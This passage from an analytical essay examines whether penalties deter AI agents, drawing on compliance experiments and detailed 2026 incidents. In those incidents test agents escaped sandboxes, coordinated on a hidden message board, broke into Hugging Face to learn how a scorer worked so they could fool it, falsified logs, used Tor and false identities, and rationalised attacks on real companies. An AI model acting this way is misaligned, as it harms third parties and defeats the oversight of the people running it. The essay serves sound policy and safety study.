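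*AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, takes a similar position. It holds that a built-in legal compliance mechanism can deter agents, but that only human principals can be punished, either for failing to build one in or for delegating carelessly. Customers might in theory insist on such mechanisms even if the law didn't require them. However, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that a similar earlier prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents without credible ways to make them safe, has not come true.

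A built-in penalty could still prevent some harms that a threat against the principal cannot, because the phone network cannot foresee every way its agent might mislead or pester customers. An agent that counted the network's legal exposure as it planned might notice the risk in a campaign that nobody had thought to forbid. But this would help only if the agent was trying to serve the network. An agent pursuing some other aim would have no reason to avoid the network's losses unless they got in the way of that aim.

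### Punishing a machine to deter people

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a proposal to convict the AI system itself. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, software that received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace for an art exhibition. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the software along with its purchases. The police later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

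The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues that courts should be able to convict an AI system that meets all the elements of an offence, just as they can convict a corporation. Abbott and Sarch largely accept that current systems cannot respond to punishment. Since nobody designs these systems to be sensitive to criminal sanctions, punishing one would not deter the others. But Abbott and Sarch argue that it could deter the people who develop, own and use AI. If a court ordered a system destroyed, for example, its owner would lose the income from it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart similarly suggested that punishing people whom no threat could have deterred, such as the insane, might make others more likely to obey the law.

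Abbott and Sarch also see some value in the public condemnation that a conviction expresses. It might give victims a sense of vindication. Because people readily attribute minds to machines, they might also lose respect for a legal system that never condemned what machines did. The drawbacks they list are conceptual confusion, harm to innocent people connected with the AI system, and the risk that treating AI as a legal wrongdoer would lead to giving it legal rights. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, could bring substantially the same benefits with less disruption.

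That conclusion seems right for deterrence. Destroying one running agent barely affects its operator if the operator can start an identical copy within minutes. Destroying the underlying model would hurt its developer, but also every customer who had used it harmlessly. A fine would give the developer a similar incentive, and a court could adjust the fine to the harm.

### Telling an agent about a fine

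A penalty could affect a language-model agent in three ways. Someone can tell the agent about a penalty while it works, the developer can penalise misconduct in training, or the law can give the agent something of its own to lose.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested what happens when an agent learns about a fine. They had twelve language models play Penny, a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system, and choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest of the five suppliers charged $2,800. Only two held an environmental certificate, and the cheaper of these charged $5,200. Penny's instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000. Some versions said it required certified suppliers, some said only that it existed, and some said following it was optional.

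The researchers also varied the penalty. The models read only a verbal description of the risk and the size of the fine. The expected fines below are the researchers' estimates. The last two columns show how often two of Google's models chose a certified supplier when the regulation required one.

| Risk of being caught | Fine | Expected fine | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | None | None | 100% | 100% |
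| "Unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 | 34% | 48% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 | 86% | 96% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 | 100% | 100% |

Compliance cost an extra $2,400, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule if the fine was small and obey it if the fine was large. When there was a fine, Gemini's choices largely followed this pattern. But Gemini complied more often with no fine than with a small one, which deterrence theory cannot explain, since even a small fine makes a violation more expensive. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of arriving late.

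Average compliance across all the penalties and wordings ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. Mentioning penalties did not substantially reduce compliance in every model tested, although Okamoto and colleagues write that it did. When the regulation required certified suppliers, five of the twelve models complied every time at every level of fine. Compliance in several others fell by only a few percentage points, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 trials. Drops in compliance were more common when the instructions said only that a regulation existed. In that version, a small fine lowered compliance from 93% to 40% in Kimi K2.5, from 71% to 20% in DeepSeek V3.2, and from 60% to 8% in Grok 4.1 Fast.

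In every version of the experiment, the fine fell on the company, and the agent had nothing at stake. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent responds to a threat against its principal. Some models responded much more than others. The experiment does not show whether a threat against the agent itself would work.

News of actual enforcement had a large effect. In versions with a small fine, the employee sometimes added that the company's Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar purchase. With this addition, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, barely changed. This resembles general deterrence, though the offender was another office of the same company, not another agent. The employee also said the legal department wanted people to keep the fine in mind, which a model could have taken as an instruction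 to comply. News that the Austin office had got away with a violation clearly lowered compliance in only two models.

Instructions from the company could cancel the effect of even a large fine. In one version, the board told staff to minimise costs and not to let fines change this if the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. The large fine made the expected fine greater than that extra cost if the chance of being caught was above one in three. The agents had read that being caught was "likely", so by the board's own test they should have complied. Gemini and Gemma never complied, while Kimi, DeepSeek and Grok complied 4% of the time.

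Delivery times and quality may have influenced these choices too, because the certified suppliers were slower and had slightly worse reviews. But without the board policy, the same five models complied at least 87% of the time under the large fine. They seem to have followed the policy's emphasis on saving money without doing the calculation it called for. This is evidence against the idea that agents will weigh penalties more rationally than people do.

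Public criticism also influenced the models. Average compliance was 94% when the assistant was told about local community groups criticising manufacturers, with no mention of a fine, compared with 69% when it was told only about the regulation.

The purchases were simulated and involved only one kind of rule, and the twelve models did not include the strongest ones from the leading laboratories. The models differed so much that the results are a poor basis for predicting how any other model will respond to a fine.

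### Penalties in training

Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A low score, which researchers often call a penalty, changes what the model is inclined to do, and it does not have to make the model expect anything to have this effect. This is closer to selective breeding than to a threat.

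Training has an important advantage over fines because one correction can reach every copy of the model. If the phone network's agent harasses customers, the model's developer can turn the logs into training examples, penalise similar messages, and release an update to all its operators. A court judgment against the network would influence other operators only if they heard about it and knew what to change. Attribution can show the developer what went wrong, and liability can give it a reason to pay for the extra training.

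However, a developer can penalise only the conduct it notices. Penalising visible signs of misconduct in training can teach a model to hide those signs while continuing the misconduct.

### Giving an agent something to lose

The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They mainly want to give systems whose goals conflict with ours a reason to cooperate, since trade could serve those goals better than conflict. If agents owned property, courts could also take it from those that caused harm.

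The threat of losing property could deter an agent only if it wanted the property for something and kept running long enough to miss it. Courts would also have to decide what counts as the same agent. If an operator runs a thousand copies of an agent and one commits fraud, it is unclear whether the other 999 should lose their money. And if a harmful copy can transfer its assets to a new one before anyone traces it, it becomes judgment-proof, much like a company that moves its assets elsewhere.

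*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town where the agents had something to lose. Ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, moved around, talked, voted and worked for credits. Each had a score called Influence, which determined its pay. The agents could punch or intimidate one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings. If an agent reported a crime and the report was proven, the offender lost Influence.

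The clearest test compared two kinds of proof, with five runs of each. In the witness runs, reports succeeded at rates based on Australian police figures, to represent cases that rely on witnesses. In the signed-record runs, the software checked each report against a signed record of every action. Agents reported about a third of crimes in both sets, but 21 of 50 reports succeeded in the witness runs, compared with 36 of 39 in the signed-record runs.

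Sanctions rarely stopped the agents that received them. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, with a median gap of one hour of game time. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time to reoffend. In two earlier studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues blocked all four kinds of crime in eight runs. No crimes occurred, but the agents still made 124 attempts.

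One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Its profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether sanctions can stop an agent that has been instructed to cause trouble. It also used only one model. The researchers had designed the record-keeping system they were testing, which gave them an interest in the result, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their code and data.

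The sanctions were also too small to deter a rational offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Because agents reported only a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Under Nerantzi and Sartor's approach, the penalty for a proven report would have to exceed about 240 points with the signed record and about 500 with witnesses. The experiment therefore cannot show how the agents would have responded to a penalty that outweighed the gain. It is also unclear whether they cared about Influence. When the researchers switched off its effects in an earlier study, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

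The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. They committed 28 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 11 in the runs with the signed record. They received only three of the 57 sanctions, so their own punishment can explain little of the difference. An earlier study showed a similar pattern over five runs of each kind. Agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record.

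This could be general deterrence, but the agents' instructions also differed. Agents with the signed record were told that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others were told only that it might be. In the earlier study, agents filed just 11 reports across the five runs with the signed record, so they had few sanctions to learn from. The statement may have had more effect than the enforcement. Results also varied widely between runs, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

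Agents that reported crimes put themselves at risk. In the main test, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Any system that relies on agents to report one another would have to protect the agents that do.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite other simulations with more encouraging results. In Wang and colleagues' *Law in Silico*, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived punishments as more severe. Vallinder and Hughes found that costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating. But in a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, Ng and Shen found that a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than sanctions or a court. These studies suggest that penalties can influence some agents in some settings, which is much weaker than the reliable response Nerantzi and Sartor's model assumes.

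### Following the law without a threat

Developers could instead train agents to obey the law whether or not anyone would be punished for breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the proposal. The agents would refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the principal. The proposal draws on agency law, which assumes that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law and remains accountable for breaking it. This helps stop principals from profiting by having others do harm for them. A company that replaces its employees with AI agents loses that safeguard unless the agents also refuse to break the law.

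A law-following agent has no reason to calculate its chance of being caught. If the trading agent treats spoofing as forbidden, it trades lawfully whether the chance of detection is 20% or zero, and gains nothing by hiding. Following the law also takes fewer steps than weighing penalties. An agent has to judge whether an action would be illegal before it can estimate the penalty, and a law-following agent can refuse at that point, without estimating the chance of a successful lawsuit and the likely damages.

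Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that such an agent is feasible but still prefer sanctions as the model. They argue that a single calculation can then handle both profit and legal compliance. They also point out that the law sometimes lets people pay instead of comply. US law generally allows a party to break a contract and pay damages if that is cheaper than performing it, and an agent that always kept its contracts would miss these savings. That seems a fairly small drawback compared with the risk of an agent that commits crimes whenever it expects to gain from them. A developer could also teach an agent which legal duties it may pay to avoid.

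Deciding what obedience requires is harder. Abbott and Sarch observe that programming a car never to run a red light is easier than programming it to run one only in unspecified emergencies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may permit actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI agents. For example, each of the retention agent's messages might be lawful even if thousands of them amount to a campaign that no human sales team could have run. Obedience is also hard to define when a law depends on intent. Spoofing is illegal because the trader intends to cancel the order, so an agent trying to obey the law needs some workable way to tell what it intends.

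A principal who profits from violations will prefer an agent that does not refuse to commit them. As with a built-in penalty, someone therefore needs a reason to make the agent follow the law, and that reason would have to come from liability or a direct legal requirement.

In some versions of the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues told the assistant that it must follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". When employees pressed it to use an uncertified supplier, this instruction raised Grok's average compliance by 76 percentage points, but GLM's by only 7. Deadline pressure was the most effective. In versions with a small fine and no such instruction, an employee's remark that the certified suppliers would take too long reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. When the instruction was added, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance.

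Training may make an agent obey more dependably than an instruction it reads alongside its other orders. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who gave an open model an extra phase of training on documents about the rules its developer wanted it to follow. This reduced a measure of misaligned behavior from 54% to 7%. But an agent that takes thousands of actions a day could still do a lot of harm even at a failure rate much lower than 7%.

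## The 2026 incidents in which no one ordered the harm

Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack real targets. If the prospect of blame can prevent accidental harm, it should have a good chance of doing so in cases like these, because the organisations behind the agents were well known and had money, lawyers and detailed logs. OpenAI was also principal, operator, developer and model host.

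### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. To see the models' full abilities, it had turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

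| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software store, which gradually becomes a message board. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Security staff link a network alert to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
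| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board, and resumes the tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents create a new board, get back online and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
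| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to evidence of the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated the agents' behavior. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

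Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly but could not say who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but they did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or on one the attacker ran privately. Matching the two companies' records identified the source. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

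The match came nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which is fast for a computer intrusion. But it depended on OpenAI investigating itself and contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face or the police might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI on their own, though an operator who wanted to stay hidden would have had no reason to help them.

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for the release of the attack's details and for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

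OpenAI bore or risked several costs from the Hugging Face incident without any court ordering it to pay. It used 3 million hours of computing time on graphics processors to investigate. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), experts valued this time at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. The company also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, was still on hold in late August, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Because OpenAI competes to release better models, that delay may well have cost it more than the investigation. The incident could also lower the initial price of the shares OpenAI was preparing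 to sell to the public.

OpenAI then removed the software store from its test environment and restricted internet access. It also began requiring automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning when it trains or tests models with tools. This requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved in the attack. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

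### Anthropic's logs and the AISI test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A later Anthropic assessment covers all four and reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

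All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside company. In each, Anthropic's model, Claude, had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
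- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

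When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Someone has to notice a harm before it can be traced and lead to precautions, so the process had failed at its first step. The January incident was in Anthropic's logs for about seven months before anyone there found it.

AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access to test what a capable human attacker could do. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

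In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also used Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor and the false names would also have made the agent harder for the volunteer to trace. An agent can thus obstruct attribution even when its operator has nothing to hide. In this case, the Tor traffic instead alerted AISI to the agent's activity by triggering its own security alert on 28 July. AISI stopped the tests within an hour.

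### Known agents, uncertain causes

Anthropic never doubted which of its models had acted, but its explanation changed considerably. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic thought this was arguably a reasonable mistake for a model told it was offline.

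By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models' behavior (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

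Experiments were a large part of the reason for the change. Anthropic edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points partway through the incident. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

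The two explanations call for different precautions. If Claude had only been misled, sealing the test environment and correcting the instructions would have been enough. If it tends to explain away warnings, it could do so in other settings, and Anthropic also has to change how it trains the model. The September explanation is still incomplete because "biased reasoning" describes what Mythos 5 did but not why. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in the model's training and did not find one.

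The motive in the Hugging Face case remains disputed. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, reports that Hugging Face's forensic investigation pointed to the same motive.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. In its August account, OpenAI accepts much of this and adds that its scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. But OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online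 as a primary driver of the incident.

Cutting off the internet would have prevented the attack under either explanation. But keeping solutions out of reach would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer. Giving agents credit for reporting that an exercise was impossible might work better.

If Wijk and colleagues are right, the prospect of a penalty helped to cause the harm. Under their instructions, agents would fail an exercise if they used a method other than the intended one. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible exercise would fail if it followed the rules, so it had nothing to lose by cheating, and the penalty gave it a reason to hide the cheating.

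Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nothing in these incidents corresponds to classical deterrence. The ExploitGym agents seem to be a partial exception, but the consequence they anticipated was failing a test, not a legal penalty.

The evidence about motive is also weaker than the evidence about who acted. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not question the research model that had led the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but it had also taken part, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands. The falsifications found were small and obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues warn that larger ones would have been harder to spot.

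### Comparing the cases

For each case, Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an autonomous agent did it and their confidence in the explanation of why. The table shows six of their 16 entries.

| Case | An agent did it | Why it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | High | Medium (contested) |
| Anthropic's four incidents | High | Medium (revised) |
| AISI test | High | Medium |
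| OpenAI agent that used a leaked access key, then invented data | High | Low |
| Agents that kept prices high in economic experiments | High | High |
| Agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer | Low | Low |

Of the 16 entries, 13 have a high rating for who acted, but only the pricing experiments have a high rating for why they acted. Experimenters can change one condition at a time and see whether the agents' behavior changes. Anthropic could do something similar after its incidents because it had the models and the transcripts, which courts and victims usually don't have.

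The high ratings for who acted measure confidence that an agent acted autonomously. That is narrower than knowing which person or company was behind it, so the ratings are not good evidence that tracing works. In most of the cases, there was little question who was behind the agent, because a developer was reporting on its own models. The matplotlib case is the only one in which an unknown outside operator was using an agent in the ordinary way, and it has the lowest rating for who acted. It is probably a better guide to what victims face when the responsible party doesn't come forward.

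### What the incident record leaves out

This record includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so it leaves out any harm that deterrence prevented. Suppose ten laboratories run similar tests, and fear of blame leads nine of them to check that their test machines are offline. If the tenth has an accident, the public learns of that failure but not of the nine successes. The 2026 incidents therefore show that the prospect of blame does not always prevent harm, but they cannot show how often it does.

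Harm that nobody noticed is also missing, and the gap appears large. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, and Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records to show that agents had been probing public data services since March, two months earlier than previously known.

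Even disclosed cases are hard to turn into comparable rates. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI the figure was 10 out of 122, or about one in 12. These rates don't show whose agents were more dangerous, because AISI gave its agents internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only break-ins, and its total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did.

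A change in the number of disclosed incidents would be just as hard to interpret. If a new law doubled the penalties for such accidents and companies then disclosed half as many, they might be taking more care or keeping quiet more often. Lemieux and Abouzeid read California's reporting law as excluding nearly all of the 2026 incidents, which leaves disclosure largely up to the companies. To measure deterrence, researchers would need counts of tests that went well, like those AISI provided, and evidence that developers do not control, like Transluce's.

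### Why the prospect of blame was not enough

The companies' conduct suggests they expected blame if one of their agents publicly harmed an outsider. OpenAI's report lists "insufficient attribution" among the risks its network controls were meant to address, so its engineers had at least thought about tracing an agent's network activity to its source. OpenAI also had a share sale to protect.

The companies had less reason to expect that outsiders would trace an accident in a private test back to them, since Hugging Face could not do so at first and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Both companies came forward anyway, so blame was close to certain once they knew what their agents had done. A company that wanted only to minimise its penalties might not have told victims who suspected nothing, unless it feared that being found out later would be worse.

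However, a penalty deters only in proportion to how likely a company thinks the harm is. Suppose a company puts the chance that its test agents will break into another firm this year at one in a million. Even if it were certain to be caught and to pay $1 billion after a break-in, the expected penalty would be only $1,000. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the expected penalty would be $10 million, but even perfect tracing cannot correct the company's estimate before the first accident.

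All three organisations seem to have misjudged the risk in some way. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and its partner did not know that their test machines were online. OpenAI had designed its controls for the threat as it understood it at the time, and did not anticipate that agents would pool their discoveries.

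OpenAI did have warnings, though. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. In June its security staff knew that agents were using the software store as a message board and a route to other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The knowledge does not seem to have reached the people at OpenAI who could have acted on it, whereas the DuPont executives who met in 1984 knew about the pollution and chose to continue. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to build a system for passing on warnings, but the system only helps if someone recognises a strange event as a warning.

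A stronger incentive might have led OpenAI to monitor these tests. It already used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them here. OpenAI had to turn off the filters to measure the models' full abilities, but monitoring the agents would not have interfered with that. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

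Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts with access to its models and customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Anthropic may have first protected what it stood to lose and given less attention to strangers' systems, as the economic model of liability would predict. It may also have simply overlooked a risk that few people had seriously considered. The AISI case supports the idea that overlooking the risk played a part. AISI does not sell models or race to release them, yet it too had no system designed to monitor its tests as they ran.

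The reactions to OpenAI's disclosure are also ambiguous. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests two days later, before any court had penalised OpenAI, which suggests it was reacting mainly to the news that such an accident was possible. AISI's agents still had internet access when they began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, four days after the disclosure. AISI may have seen little connection to its own work, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment and AISI had deliberately opened its own. Other organisations learned from the disclosure both that agents could do this and that a company would be blamed for it, so their later precautions don't show which lesson mattered more.

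## Failures that a penalty on the principal cannot prevent

A laboratory that wants to avoid Anthropic's accident can check that its test machines are offline. It would have a much harder time deciding what to do about a model that dismisses evidence that it is attacking a real company. A court could award the same damages for either failure, but the laboratory would only know how to prevent the open connection.

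### Four questions about a failure

Four questions help to separate the failures that a penalty can prevent from those it cannot:

1. **Foresight:** Could the principal foresee this kind of harm?
2. **Precaution:** Did a known precaution reduce it?
3. **Control:** Would the penalty land on whoever controls that precaution?
4. **Repair:** Could payment afterwards make the harm good?

A company that does not foresee a harm expects almost no penalty for it, whatever a court might later award. If it foresees the harm but knows no way to reduce it, it can only respond by using the agent less. Threatening a company that cannot take the necessary precaution itself achieves nothing unless the company can pass the threat on to someone who can, for example through a contract.

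Whether a harm can be repaired matters for prevention as well as for victims. Damages can match the harm only if the loss can be measured in money and the defendant can afford to pay. Deterrence also relies on occasional failures, because companies learn from seeing others pay damages. Those failures are tolerable if victims can recover what they lost.

| Failure | Foresight | Precaution | Control | Repair | Can a penalty on the principal prevent it? |
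|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless configuration | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Badly specified goal | In outline | Partial | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Agent hijacked by text it reads | In outline | Partial | Split | Depends on what the attacker takes | It can limit the damage |
| Misalignment missed in testing | In outline | None that is reliable | Only if the developer pays | Depends on the harm | Rarely |
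| Interaction of several owners' agents | Seldom | Few | No | Usually | Rarely |
| Agent still running after its principal is gone | Yes | Yes | No | Only if someone else pays | Rarely |
| Irreversible mass harm | Disputed | None that is reliable | Only up to the developer's assets | No | Very little |

### Careless configuration and badly specified goals

Penalties work best against careless configuration. Anyone who runs a hacking agent on a test machine can imagine that the machine might be online, and can check in seconds with a short program that tries to reach an outside website. The check is so cheap that even a small expected penalty justifies it. Suppose it costs $500 and a break-in would do $10 million of harm. A company certain to pay for that harm should run the check if doing so lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one in 20,000. If the company expects to pay only half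 the time, the threshold is one in 10,000.

Anthropic's models got online in tests that an outside company built, so the laboratory's control over the failure is slightly less clear. A penalty on the laboratory alone gives that company no direct reason to be careful, but the laboratory can require it by contract to check the tests for internet access, or run the check itself. Well-funded organisations still made such mistakes in 2026, so a penalty will not prevent all of them.

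A company that tells an agent to reduce customer churn can expect the agent to try something unwelcome, even if the company cannot guess what. Ordinary people seem to think users can foresee rather little. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 people about a typical user who told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how foreseeable the outcome was at 38.1 for the user and 67.9 for the AI system.

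A second experiment varied the instructions. The user's average rating was 81 when the user ordered the hacking, 42.3 when the user asked only for money, and 41.3 when the AI system chose both the goal and the means. Participants apparently thought a user who set a dangerously vague goal was no better able to foresee the harm than one who had not set the goal.

A jury with these intuitions might excuse a careless user in a negligence case. But individual ratings varied widely, and jurors would probably expect more of a phone network with a legal department. The network can also take useful precautions, such as capping the number of messages, forbidding particular tactics and having someone read a sample before a campaign begins. These help mainly with problems the network has thought of. For example, a cap of two messages a week wouldn't prevent its agent from sending two cruel ones.

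### Hijacked agents and misalignment that tests miss

Krook lists misalignment, error and prompt injection as ways an agent can depart from its user's instructions. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text the agent will read. An operator can foresee such attacks but cannot rule out that one will succeed, because many agents have to read text written by strangers to do their jobs, and no known training makes a model reject every malicious instruction.

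Several parties can help limit the harm from a hijacked agent. The operator decides what the agent can reach, the developer influences how easily an attacker can fool the model, and a website's owner can remove malicious text from the site. The attacker deserves the penalty most but is often hard to find. A penalty on the operator might persuade it to keep customers' bank details away from an agent that reads incoming email. That would reduce what an attacker could get, but would not make the agent harder to hijack. Although payment could replace stolen money, it could not make leaked medical records private again.

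Misalignment can get through testing even if the developer knows what to worry about. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and behavior, had described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind the 2026 incidents. It therefore knew about these tendencies but did not know when they would appear or how to remove them reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, so better configuration would not have been a complete solution either.

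Operators are in a worse position than developers. The phone network can restrict its agent but cannot retrain the model, so a penalty on the network affects training only if the network can pass some of the cost back to the developer. If a court makes the developer pay directly, the penalty falls on the party that controls training, but the developer still has no reliable precaution to take.

### Agents with several owners, or none

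Agents can do harm together even if each one works as its owner intended. Suppose the pricing agents of ten shops settle on high prices, as agents have done in economic experiments, and customers overpay by $2 million. Each owner sees only that their own agent earns a good profit. Krook compares multi-agent systems to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

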